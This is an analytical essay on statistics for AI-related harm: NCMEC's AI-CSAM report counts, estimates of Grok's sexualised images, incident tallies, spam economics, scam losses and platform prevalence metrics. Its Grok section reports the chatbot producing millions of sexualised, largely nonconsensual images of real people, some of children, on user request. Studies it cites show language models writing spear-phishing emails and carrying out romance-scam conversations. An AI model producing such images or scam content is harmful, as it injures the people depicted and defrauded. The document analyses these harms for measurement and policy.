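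The confusion began with what was being counted. The CyberTipline form has a single "Generative AI" box, and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* criticised NCMEC for relying on it. NCMEC's technical documentation reserves the box for files believed to contain generated content. Companies also tick it for known CSAM images in training data, for text prompts that ask for CSAM, and for users who upload known CSAM images to an AI tool. If a company ticks the box without adding details, nobody outside the company can tell why.

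Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, asked NCMEC for more specific options on its reporting form. NCMEC replied that it was rebuilding its reporting system, but that companies decide how much to disclose and Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their hashes. The form was confusing, but Amazon could have explained its reports in one sentence in the free-text field. As late as June 2026, a US senator, Ossoff (2026), was asking NCMEC to define "generative AI nexus", its term for a report's link to generative AI, and to break down each year's total.

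By then NCMEC had published a breakdown for 2025:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | about 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through an AI tool, with no text prompt | over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what AI did | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
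| CSAM in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | over 3,000 |

The rows add up to about 1.43 million, roughly 70,000 less than the reported total. Rounding may explain some of the gap, but the gap is larger than the entire total for 2024.

### What Amazon's reviewers found

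Most of Amazon's reports were not matches to real abuse images, although Pfefferkorn's letter at first treated them that way. In April 2026, Amazon (2026) told the Senate that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 items flagged in 2025 and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, or about one in 251. The company retracted the other 1,093,671.

A scanner can be accurate on nearly every file and still produce flags that are nearly all wrong. The share of flags that are right is

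share right = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·a)

where b is the share of scanned files that really are CSAM, h is the chance that the scanner flags such a file, and a is the chance that it flags a harmless one. Amazon gives the number of items it scanned only as "billions". If it was two billion, the scanner flagged about one harmless file in 1,800. But confirmed CSAM was much rarer than that, at about two files per million, so the false alarms swamped the true ones.

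Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, to miss as little as possible. This makes sense for cleaning training data, where throwing away a harmless picture does little harm. But a loose threshold is a poor basis for a statistic, because the number of false alarms grows with the number of files scanned, regardless of how much abuse there is. Software can now produce reports at almost no cost, so a count of automated reports can mislead in the same way as a count of posts.

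Amazon's retraction also changes the growth rate. The published totals rose 22-fold, from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 figure is between 330,000 (the sum of the other published categories) and 400,000. The 2024 figure may need correcting too. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's AI unit filed 30,759 reports that year, and if all of them were linked to AI, only about 36,000 of the 67,000 came from anyone else. The rise outside Amazon was therefore between fivefold and elevenfold.

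Even that is growth in reports, many of which have not been publicly reviewed, and companies have changed how they report. NCMEC added the option to mark a file as AI-generated only in October 2023, so for most of that year companies had no standard way to mark one. The next change will instead lower the count. Amazon now has people check detections from the public web before it files a report, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. If it had done this in 2025, it would have filed about 4,400 of these reports instead of 1.1 million. The total for 2026 may therefore fall sharply even if the abuse of children with AI gets worse.

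### What remains alarming

In January 2026 Pfefferkorn concluded from Bloomberg's findings that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". That conclusion relied partly on a remark by the head of the CyberTipline that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, is hard to reconcile with that remark unless the CyberTipline head meant only reports about training data, and the breakdown lists more than 12,000 even of those.

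NCMEC now says that over 182,000 reports in 2025 involved people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. That total combines three rows in the table, and 145,000 of the reports involve users who uploaded a CSAM file to an AI tool without a text prompt. These uploads are serious, since the file may show a real child, but it is unclear from the category's description whether the tool produced anything. The firmest figure for generated material is the smallest of the three, the 7,000 or more reports of people generating or possessing it.

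The checkbox that inflated the total also misses cases. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled just over 11,000. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) reports that Pfefferkorn had found the same weakness in interviews with platforms, which were confident of detecting AI-generated CSAM but did not label it consistently. NCMEC gives the 158,000 only as a three-year total, so the figure can't show how fast generated material is growing.

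NCMEC also counts people. It reports more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, though its annual report gives the same number for the period since 2023. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. The count is a minimum because it includes only identified children, and surveys of victims can reach others. But each unit is a child, so a scanner setting could not have added a million to the total.

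### Rebuilding the Grok estimate

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3.0 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29.

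This total is an estimate from a random sample, and anyone can recalculate it from the figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH sampled 20,000 images and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. It then applied that share to all the images Grok had posted, about 4.62 million, to reach 3,002,712. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of 23,338 across all the images.

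The two estimates are not equally precise. When k of n sampled images have some feature, the 95% sampling margin, as a fraction of the estimate, is about

1.96 × √((1 − k/n) / k)

The margin of error is 1% for the total estimated from the 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or about 30,000 images either way. For the total estimated from the 101 images of children, it is 19%, which gives a range of roughly 18,800 to 27,900. This second margin depends almost entirely on how many images of children the sample happened to contain. Reducing it to 5% would have required about 1,500 such images, and therefore a sample of about 300,000.

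Classification adds further error. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to sort the images, with an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the software finds. The true number is the flagged number times precision divided by recall. If the score describes the sorting of sexualised images, the true total could be as low as 2.7 million (90% precision, perfect recall) or as high as 3.3 million (perfect precision, 90% recall). This error is ten times the sampling margin. CCDH also checked every image of a child by hand. This removes false positives but cannot recover images that the software missed, so classification error is more likely to have made the 23,000 figure too low than too high.

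CCDH's definition matters more than either kind of error. It covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, but also of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. Others who sampled Grok's images defined the unit differently and got different shares:

| Source | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
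| AI Forensics | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | Person in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| CCDH | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | Sexualised image of anyone, swimwear included | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1 – 7 | Sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% of images |
| AI Forensics | Jan 13 – 14 | Person in minimal attire | Under 10% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | Feb 19 – Mar 27 | User asked for an intimate image of a real person and got it | 3% of conversations |

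The best evidence of a fall comes from AI Forensics, a European research group that reported the same measure twice, first in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and then in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X restricted image generation to paying users between the two. The fall applies only to X, since Grok's own app and website continued to produce more explicit images than X allowed.

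### Consent and the number of people depicted

The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reported that CCDH had not looked at the users' prompts or the original photographs, and so could not say how many of the images were edits of real photographs, how many of those photographs were already sexualised, or how many of the people shown had consented. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* noted at the time that adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to gain attention, so some of the people shown had consented. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public list of incidents, nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

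The sample also cannot show how many people were depicted. Three million images could be of three million people or of a few thousand. Conger and colleagues cite the forum Mr. Deepfakes, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 each. Nothing suggests that the same ratio holds for Grok, where making another image took one more line of text.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public conversations with Grok for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a study from Delft University of Technology. They could still retrieve a generated image from 50,041 of them. An AI model flagged 2,643 of those 50,041 as requests for intimate images of real people that Grok had fulfilled. One annotator reviewed every flag and confirmed 1,526, or 58%. Without this review, their estimate would have been 5.3% of the 50,041 conversations instead of 3.05%.

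As a rough test of consent, they checked how each request was worded. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in 57 of the 1,526 conversations and referred to somebody else in the other 1,469. That suggests consent was uncommon, though some of those other people may have agreed to the request, and some users may have falsely claimed to be the person in the picture.

The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the conversations. About 86% of the conversations targeted just one person each. The study doesn't give the number of victims, because it counts a person again in each conversation that targets them. Two celebrities, for example, each appear in 28 conversations.

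The figures of 65% and 3% do not show that the problem shrank. Fontana and colleagues sampled conversations after X had brought in its restrictions, and they counted a picture of someone in a swimsuit only if a user had asked Grok for an intimate image. They say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. They also had to leave out 1,436 conversations because the images had disappeared. If all of those had been abusive, the rate would be 5.8%. That assumption is extreme, but abusive images are probably the most likely to disappear.

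### Tallies of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is one of the best-known lists of events in which AI caused harm. Members of the public submit news stories, and the database merges stories about the same event into one entry. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), the database's count grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and passed the 2024 total within the first ten months of 2025.

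A single incident can cover millions of images. The OECD's list has one entry for the 3 million Grok images and another, *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Sexually Abusive and Offensive Content, Prompting Public Outcry* (OECD, 2026), for an earlier stage of the same wave. Together they add two to the total, as two minor car crashes would. When images cost almost nothing to generate, their number can therefore increase enormously while the incident count barely changes.

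Journalists do the detecting here, and their interest in AI has grown. It helps to write the count as a product:

reported incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms that reach the list

Suppose reported incidents double in a year. If use of AI also doubled and coverage stayed the same, harm per use did not change. If use doubled and journalists also became 50% more likely to report a given harm, harm per use fell by a third. Santoro (2026) makes the same point in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, and adds that each explanation calls for a different policy and that no one can tell from the count alone which is right. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects media scrutiny. He also thinks that the reported cases are a fraction of the real ones and that news is still one of the best public sources.

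Sorting the incidents by type helps somewhat when there is no denominator. Researchers at MIT FutureTech use a language model to read the news stories and classify each incident by kind of harm and severity, a method they have not fully validated. Reports of malicious AI use, mostly for scams and disinformation, rose eightfold between 2022 and 2025, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. A general rise in media attention would tend to lift every category, so it can't fully explain these changes. Journalists may still have shifted their attention from one topic to another.

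The MIT group, the AI Incident Database and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact are also borrowing methods from disease surveillance. Epidemiologists have long worked with case counts that depend on who gets tested. The project aims to place each type of incident in a phase, from rare through rapidly expanding to endemic, using estimates of how widely people use the technology and how often it does harm. This would be an improvement if the estimates of use are reliable.

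### Choosing a denominator

Regulators know how many times self-driving cars crashed and how many miles they drove, so they can compare crashes per million miles between companies and years. Santoro, who advises the incident project, argues that almost no other use of AI has a denominator this good.

An injury rate in medicine can use several denominators. Suppose in one month a hospital records 10 injuries in which AI played some part. In the same month, AI was involved in the care of 1,000 patients, doctors made 5,000 decisions after seeing an AI recommendation, and the software produced 200,000 outputs, most of which nobody read. The injury rate is 1% per patient, 0.2% per decision or 0.005% per output. All three rates are correct, but a software vendor would prefer to report the last because it is the lowest.

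Whether to use a rate depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether a tool is safe enough to sell needs to know the harm per use, but deciding how many investigators to hire requires the total, which still rises if use grows faster than the rate falls.

As a denominator for generated content, the number of items produced has the same weakness as the count. If Grok's users had made twice as many harmless pictures, the abusive share would have dropped by almost half with the same number of people abused. Miles driven work well for cars partly because each mile takes fuel and time, which limits how many pointless miles people drive. A denominator for AI-generated harm should likewise be something that software can't easily inflate, such as the number of people who use the tool or the number whose pictures are exposed to it.

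## Measuring losses and defence costs, using the record of spam

Software can increase the number of messages more easily than it can increase victims' losses or companies' spending on protection. Email spam is the longest record of how these quantities change when an extra message costs almost nothing, and researchers measured it carefully long before language models could write a convincing message.

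### When one more message pays

A spammer gains from sending one more message as long as

p × G > c

where p is the chance that the recipient buys something or falls for the fraud, G is the sender's profit when that happens, and c is the cost of sending the message. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, apply this rule to all direct marketing. They cite estimates of $250 to $1,000 for sending a thousand paper letters, and a little under $80 for delivering a million spam messages. If each sale brings a profit of $50, the cheapest paper mailing pays when one letter in 200 leads to a sale. Spam pays at one message in 625,000.

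The rule sets a minimum response rate, c/G, but no maximum number of messages. When c falls, the sender can add people who are less likely to respond and write again to those who ignored earlier messages. Suppose a spammer has 100 million addresses and makes a profit of $50 per sale. The first message to each address has a one-in-a-million chance of a sale, the second has half that chance, the third has a third of it, and so on.

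| Cost per million messages | Messages worth sending to each address | Total messages | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5 | 500 million | about 230 |
| $1 | 50 | 5 billion | about 450 |
| $0.10 | 500 | 50 billion | about 680 |

The number of messages rises a hundredfold and the number of sales triples. Real response rates won't follow this exact pattern, but as long as they stay above zero, another message is worth sending if it costs little enough.

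### What 350 million messages earned

Kanich and colleagues measured p by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Storm's master servers sent orders through relay machines to the infected computers that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of the relays and edited the orders passing through them, so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. They sent no spam of their own except to test accounts. At the copy of an online pharmacy, they counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page, and took no payment details.

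In 26 days, almost 350 million pharmacy messages produced 28 sales, or about one per 12.5 million messages. The orders would have brought in $2,731.88. An advertiser usually kept about half, or roughly $3.90 per million messages. An advertiser paying the going rate of $80 per million would have lost heavily, and Kanich and colleagues calculated that delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to break even. They suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves.

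The researchers thought they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which suggests the whole pharmacy campaign brought in around $7,000 a day. With only 28 sales, chance alone could move that estimate to anywhere between about $5,000 and $10,000. Even the top of that range is far below the millions of dollars a day that a security researcher at IBM had been widely quoted as saying Storm earned. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their response rate to other campaigns, which might sell different things in different ways.

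Ranking countries by message count was also misleading. The United States received far more of Storm's spam than any other country, but it had the lowest response rate of the countries compared. India, Pakistan and Bulgaria had the highest. The researchers attributed most of the difference to filtering and users' experience with spam.

Storm's software varied each message by filling templates with words from lists. The number of distinct spam messages therefore stopped being a measure of effort at least 15 years before language models became common. Yet some anti-spam laws still set penalties by the number of messages.

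### What spammers could not multiply

A spammer who sells goods also needs a website, a supplier and a bank that will accept card payments. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this chain from nearly a billion web links collected over three months of 2010. The links led to almost 18 million distinct domains (names such as example.com). They then placed over 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and software, and obtained bank details for 76 of them.

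Those 76 transactions involved only 13 banks. Three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, assuming that every site in a given sales programme used the same bank. The transactions mostly supported this assumption.

The number of domains mainly reflected how particular spammers worked. The botnet Rustock sent links to 13.6 million domains, while MegaD sent 1.2 million links to just four. A spammer could replace a blocked domain for under a dollar, but opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept the business. An investigator estimating how much these spammers could sell would have learned more from the list of willing banks than from the billion links.

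### What spam cost everyone else

Spammers' takings were small, but other people paid a great deal to keep spam out. Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), separate four quantities that published estimates often mix:

- criminal revenue, the gross receipts from the crime;
- direct losses, such as stolen money and the time a victim spends recovering an account;
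- indirect losses, such as the business a bank loses when people stop trusting online banking;
- defence costs, such as filters, police work and the inconvenience of missing a genuine message that a filter blocked.

To find the cost to society, they add up everything on this list except criminal revenue, which the victims' direct losses already include.

By their account, the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. If the other two-thirds earned money at the same rate, prevention cost over 120 times what spammers made. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brings spammers and their merchants about $200 million in revenue worldwide, a ratio of about 100 to one.

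The two ratios agree more closely than the figures used to calculate them. Scaling up the botnet's earnings gives about $8 million for all spammers. Rao and Reiley's figure, which also includes the merchants' sales, is 25 times as large. They also compare American costs with worldwide revenue, and using the same area for both would give a ratio above 100. The exact ratio is uncertain, but measuring the harm of spam by spammers' income would have missed nearly all of it.

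Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found much the same pattern. New kinds of computer crime cost a typical citizen tens of cents a year. Payment fraud cost tens of dollars, and so did defending against the botnets and other infrastructure behind both kinds of crime. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012 but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments.

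Counting items had also led people to misjudge the criminals. The 2012 study describes persistent over-reporting of phishing websites, which imitate a real company to steal passwords or money. Some police forces concluded that the problem was too large and scattered to tackle, even though a small number of gangs was behind many of the incidents. After the Dutch police shut down a botnet called Bredolab, reports put the number of infected machines at 30 million. The true number was probably about 3 million. One machine can appear under many internet addresses, so it can be counted more than once.

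### Why defence costs are hard to use alone

Defence costs include what people choose to spend, so they can change even when spammers do nothing new. A company that buys a filter it doesn't need raises the measured cost of spam, and one that cancels a working filter lowers it until the resulting losses occur. An analyst therefore has to report defence costs and losses together, preferably for several years.

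A high defence bill can also be a sign of waste. Anderson and colleagues describe a test for governments, which is to spend more on defence only while each extra dollar reduces direct and indirect losses by at least a dollar. They concluded in both studies that countries should spend less on defences such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals.

The average defence cost per message also can't tell us how much another million messages would add to the cost of defence. A filter already trained to recognise one campaign blocks further copies for almost nothing, while a small campaign of a new kind may require expensive work. Most defence spending also protects against several crimes at once, so any division between them is partly arbitrary. Anderson and colleagues refused to add up their own table because some rows were rough guesses many times larger than the best-measured ones,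 and they feared that people would quote the total without the warnings.

### Herley's argument about labour

A pharmacy website can take an order without anyone talking to the customer, but in a scam that offers strangers a share of a hidden fortune, someone has to answer each person who replies, sometimes at length, before any money arrives. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, uses this difference to explain why scammers mention Nigeria even though many people already associated it with scams. On one website that catalogued these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

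A scammer can send the first email for almost nothing, but loses hours to people who reply and later realise it is a scam. An absurd story keeps most of these people from replying. A more believable email would find more victims, but the time wasted on other replies would be worth more than the extra victims paid.

In Herley's model, a share d of the population would eventually pay. Each of them brings the scammer a net gain G, and each conversation with anyone else costs C. Talking to everyone is profitable only if

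d > C / (G + C)

If C is a hundredth of G, at least one person in 101 has to be a potential victim. When potential victims are rarer than that, the scammer has to be selective. Let t be the share of potential victims whom the scammer talks to, and f the share of everyone else. A scammer who becomes less selective raises both, and f rises faster and faster compared with t. Profit is highest where

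dt/df = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

The left side is the gain in t for a small increase in f. When C falls, the right side falls, so being less selective becomes profitable.

Herley gives values of t and f for a scammer who can tell a random potential victim from a random other person 90% of the time. We can use them to calculate what happens if conversations become a hundred times cheaper. The table assumes a million people, of whom 100 would pay.

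| | A conversation costs 1/100 of the gain | A conversation costs 1/10,000 of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| People the scammer talks to | about 295 | about 182,000 |
| Victims | 5 | 82 |
| Victims per 1,000 conversations | about 18 | about 0.45 |

The number of conversations rises about 600-fold and the number of victims about 16-fold. Counting conversations would overstate the growth in harm, but harm would still be growing fast. The success rate per conversation would fall by more than 95%, which an analyst could easily mistake for an improvement.

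Language models can do this work. On OpenAI's cheap GPT-6 Luna, 20,000 tokens of replies (about 15,000 words) cost one cent, plus the cost of having the model reread the conversation. Higher volume could then lead to higher losses again, because the cost of talking to potential victims had kept scammers from pursuing most of them.

The calculation shows the most that cheap conversation could do under Herley's assumptions. It assumes a single scammer who knows how common victims are and faces no competition, and that everyone who is fooled can get the money to the scammer. Herley points out that thieves may steal passwords by the million but still have to recruit people to move the stolen money. If difficulty collecting payments becomes the next limit on scams, cheaper conversation will add fewer victims than the table suggests.

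### Evidence since language models arrived

Spammers have adopted AI. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam they examined from April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, the share was 14%. These percentages do not measure harm, because a spammer who replaces templates like Storm's with a language model may not take any more money from victims.

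Phishing trials come closer to measuring losses, because they measure how people respond. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test emails to 101 participants. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails that human experts tailored to each person, and also 54% for emails from an AI system that researched each target and wrote the email without help. With some human editing, the AI's rate was 56%.

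With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54% figures is roughly 20 percentage points, so the trial can't show that AI and experts were equally good. It does show that automated tailoring did much better than generic messages. A click is several steps from a loss, though, and someone who clicks may never enter a password.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel and colleagues, 2025) tests the part of a scammer's work that matters most to Herley's argument. It studies romance scams in which the fraudster builds trust over weeks before proposing an investment. The researchers interviewed people who had worked in such operations and judged that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that software could take over. They then had participants chat for a week with either a human operator or a language model, without knowing which. At the end, 46% complied with a request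 from the model and 18% with one from the humans. The experiment was small and nobody lost any savings, but it is good evidence that a model can do the work that used to limit the scale of these scams.

### What official loss figures show

If software were turning conversations into money on a large scale, the effect should eventually appear in reported losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center holds the largest American collection of such reports. It received more than a million complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). It received 859,000 complaints in 2024, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

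Complaints and losses can grow at very different rates. Complaints about cryptocurrency cash machines, which scammers direct victims to use, rose by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025, from 10,593 to more than 13,000, while losses rose by 58%, from $246 million to $389 million. In a separate set of consumer reports collected by the Federal Trade Commission, fraud losses rose by 25% in 2024 to $12.5 billion, while the number of fraud reports barely changed. The share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money to it rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024.

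The FBI's 2025 report was the first to give AI its own section. It lists 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

The average loss in AI-related complaints is high because so much of the money comes from investment scams, which account for $632 million of the $893 million lost, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI's broad category of cyber-enabled fraud, which includes investment and romance scams, made up 45% of complaints and $17.7 billion of losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That also works out at about $39,000 per complaint, so the AI-related average doesn't show that AI doubles the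 loss from a fraud.

### Three weaknesses of loss figures

Many victims never report, so the official total can rise merely because more of them come forward, as a tally of AI incidents can. Surveys can reach people who didn't complain, but a single answer can distort the estimate, as Herley and Dinei Florêncio described in 2011. In a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 260 million American adults, each answer stands for 260,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000, truthfully or not, adds $13 billion to the national estimate.

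A few large cases also make up much of the total. In 2025, the 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency were about 18% of all complaints but accounted for $11.3 billion, more than half of all losses. Their average loss was about $62,000, compared with less than $12,000 for the other complaints. Losses vary even more within each group, which the averages don't show. If 99 people lose $500 and one loses $2 million, the average loss is about $20,500, which is close to the FBI's overall figure but far from what anyone in the group lost. Publishing the median loss and the share of losses from the largest 1% of complaints would show how much the total depends on a few cases. It would also help to publish the number of people who lost more than they could afford, since losing $5,000 may hurt one victim more than losing $500,000 hurts another.

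The hardest problem is attributing losses to AI. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the FBI's category consists of complaints that refer to AI. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, so the category must miss many cases. For this reason, SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor. But a complaint may also mention AI because the scammer promised profits from an AI trading program, or because the victim only suspected that a voice was fake. The figure is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for losses from crimes committed with AI.

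Even a perfect list of AI-assisted frauds wouldn't measure the losses that AI caused, because some of the victims would have lost the same money to a scammer who didn't use AI. The effect of AI is the difference between what people lost and what they would have lost without it, and victims' complaints don't show the second amount.

Investigators who seize a scam operation's files could compare how often conversations handled by software and by employees ended in a payment, and how much each kind cost to run. Kanich and colleagues obtained similar figures for pharmacy spam in less than a month by watching the messages from inside the network that sent them.

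## Measuring how many people the content reaches

Analysts can measure the harm from fraud by how much money victims lose. A false rumour or a hateful video usually causes no measurable financial loss, so they need another way to distinguish posts that may have done damage from posts that nobody noticed. They usually use reach, which is the number of people who see an item or the number of views it receives.

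A large share of items may get no views. YouTube reported that 80.5% of the videos it removed between April and June 2019 had never been viewed, and the share was 64.7% in the last quarter of that year. The number of removals was therefore a poor measure of harm to viewers.

### Prevalence as a share of views

Large platforms report reach as a rate, which they call prevalence:

view-based prevalence = views of harmful content / all views

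Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) uses an example to explain why it measures views: hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than hate speech seen 10 times in 30 minutes. YouTube calls its view-based measure the violative view rate.

Prevalence is the share of views that go to harmful content, so it depends on what people watch rather than how many videos exist. Suppose a platform has a million views a day, and 1,000 of them go to harmful videos, so prevalence is 0.1%. If someone uploads 10,000 more harmful videos and nobody watches them, prevalence stays at 0.1%. If each new video takes one view away from something harmless, prevalence rises to 1.1%.

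Facebook had also been publishing the share of removed hate speech that its software found before any user reported it. That share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) pointed out that it doesn't show what the company missed. Cheap generation makes this weakness worse, because many crude posts that software catches easily would push the share up even if the posts people see stay the same.

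### Estimating prevalence from a sample

Platforms can't review every view, so they take a random sample of views and have people judge the content. This gives popular content more weight, because a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be picked than a post seen once, as Facebook (2019) explains.

Violations are so rare that reviewers of a simple random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless videos. YouTube therefore uses software to give each video a risk score, sorts views into five groups, and samples the riskier groups more heavily. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google paid for, illustrates the method with a hypothetical day on which reviewers check 4,000 views. The table below uses Barnett's groups and sample sizes. The violation counts are invented, but close to the average that Barnett's rates would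 produce.

| Risk group | Share of all views | Views sampled | Violations found | Added to the estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 2,098 | 1 | 0.038 |
| Low | 10% | 828 | 4 | 0.048 |
| Middle | 5% | 584 | 6 | 0.051 |
| High | 1% | 256 | 13 | 0.051 |
| No score | 4% | 234 | 1 | 0.017 |

The estimate weights each group's violation rate by its share of all views:

prevalence = sum over groups of (share of all views × violations found / views sampled)

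This gives about 0.21%. Dividing the 25 violations by 4,000 would overstate the rate threefold, at 0.63%, because the reviewers deliberately looked more often where they expected violations. The estimate is also sensitive to a few findings in the lowest-risk group, where one more violation would raise it by 0.04 percentage points, about ten times as much as one more in the high-risk group.

A single day's estimate is therefore rough. In Barnett's example, the 95% margin is about 0.11 points around a true rate of 0.20%. Averaging 91 such days cuts the margin to about 0.011 points, close to what YouTube was publishing at the time. A quarterly figure can show a slow trend, but a bad weekend could disappear into it. (Barnett's conclusion puts YouTube's rate at about 0.01%, which is roughly the margin of error. The rate in his table is 0.18%.)

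Reviewers' time limits how often a platform can do this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model labels the sampled views so that a safety team can produce daily estimates. The team checks the model against examples with trusted labels. This check is important because in the Delft study of Grok, a human reviewer rejected 42% of an AI model's flags.

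### What a low rate can hide

YouTube's rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. This is good evidence that violating videos now make up a smaller share of views, but it doesn't show that people see fewer of them. YouTube declined to disclose the number of violating views when it launched the metric in 2021, the NZ Herald reported. At 0.085%, every billion views include 850,000 violating ones. If total views grew more than eightfold between those two quarters, the number of violating views rose.

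YouTube also states that its confidence intervals don't account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless video in 1,000 as a violation, that alone would add 0.1 percentage points to the rate, more than the whole rate reported for late 2024. Reviewers must therefore make this mistake less often than that, but the published figure doesn't show how many violations they miss, and if they miss half, the true rate is twice as high.

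The rate excludes spam and live broadcasts. Leaving out spam is a serious gap for anyone studying cheaply generated content, because bulk material is the easiest kind to generate cheaply.

The platform decides what counts as a violation. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, and its rate rose slightly as a result. Outsiders may define violations differently. The Global Disinformation Index, a group that studies how harmful content earns money, identified 100 English-language channels that it classes as publishers of hate speech, and estimated that they would earn $13.3 million from advertising in 2026. In *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money*, Woods (2026) reports that one of these channels, earning an estimated $2.2 million a year, was still online in September with content that may break YouTube's rules. If YouTube's reviewers consider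 a video acceptable, its views don't count towards the rate.

Facebook's figure for bullying has a similar limit. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021), the figure was 14 to 15 views per 10,000 in the third quarter of 2021, but it covered only cases the company could judge without more information, such as a report from the victim. A remark that only the target would recognise as cruel probably wouldn't be included.

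A low prevalence rate doesn't prove that enforcement is good either. According to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, Facebook's own researchers estimated that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech, and the company responded by pointing to its prevalence figures. Both numbers could be right, because hate speech can be a tiny share of all views on a huge platform even if the platform removes very little of it.

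Prevalence also gives every violating view the same weight, whether the video advertises a casino or incites violence. Separate rates for each kind of violation help, but they still give every view within a kind the same weight.

### The same number of views, concentrated on a few people

Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* explains that a person who looks at the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. If 1,000 people each view 1,000 items and 1,000 of those million views are harmful, view-based prevalence is 0.1% whether everyone saw one harmful item or one person had all 1,000 harmful views.

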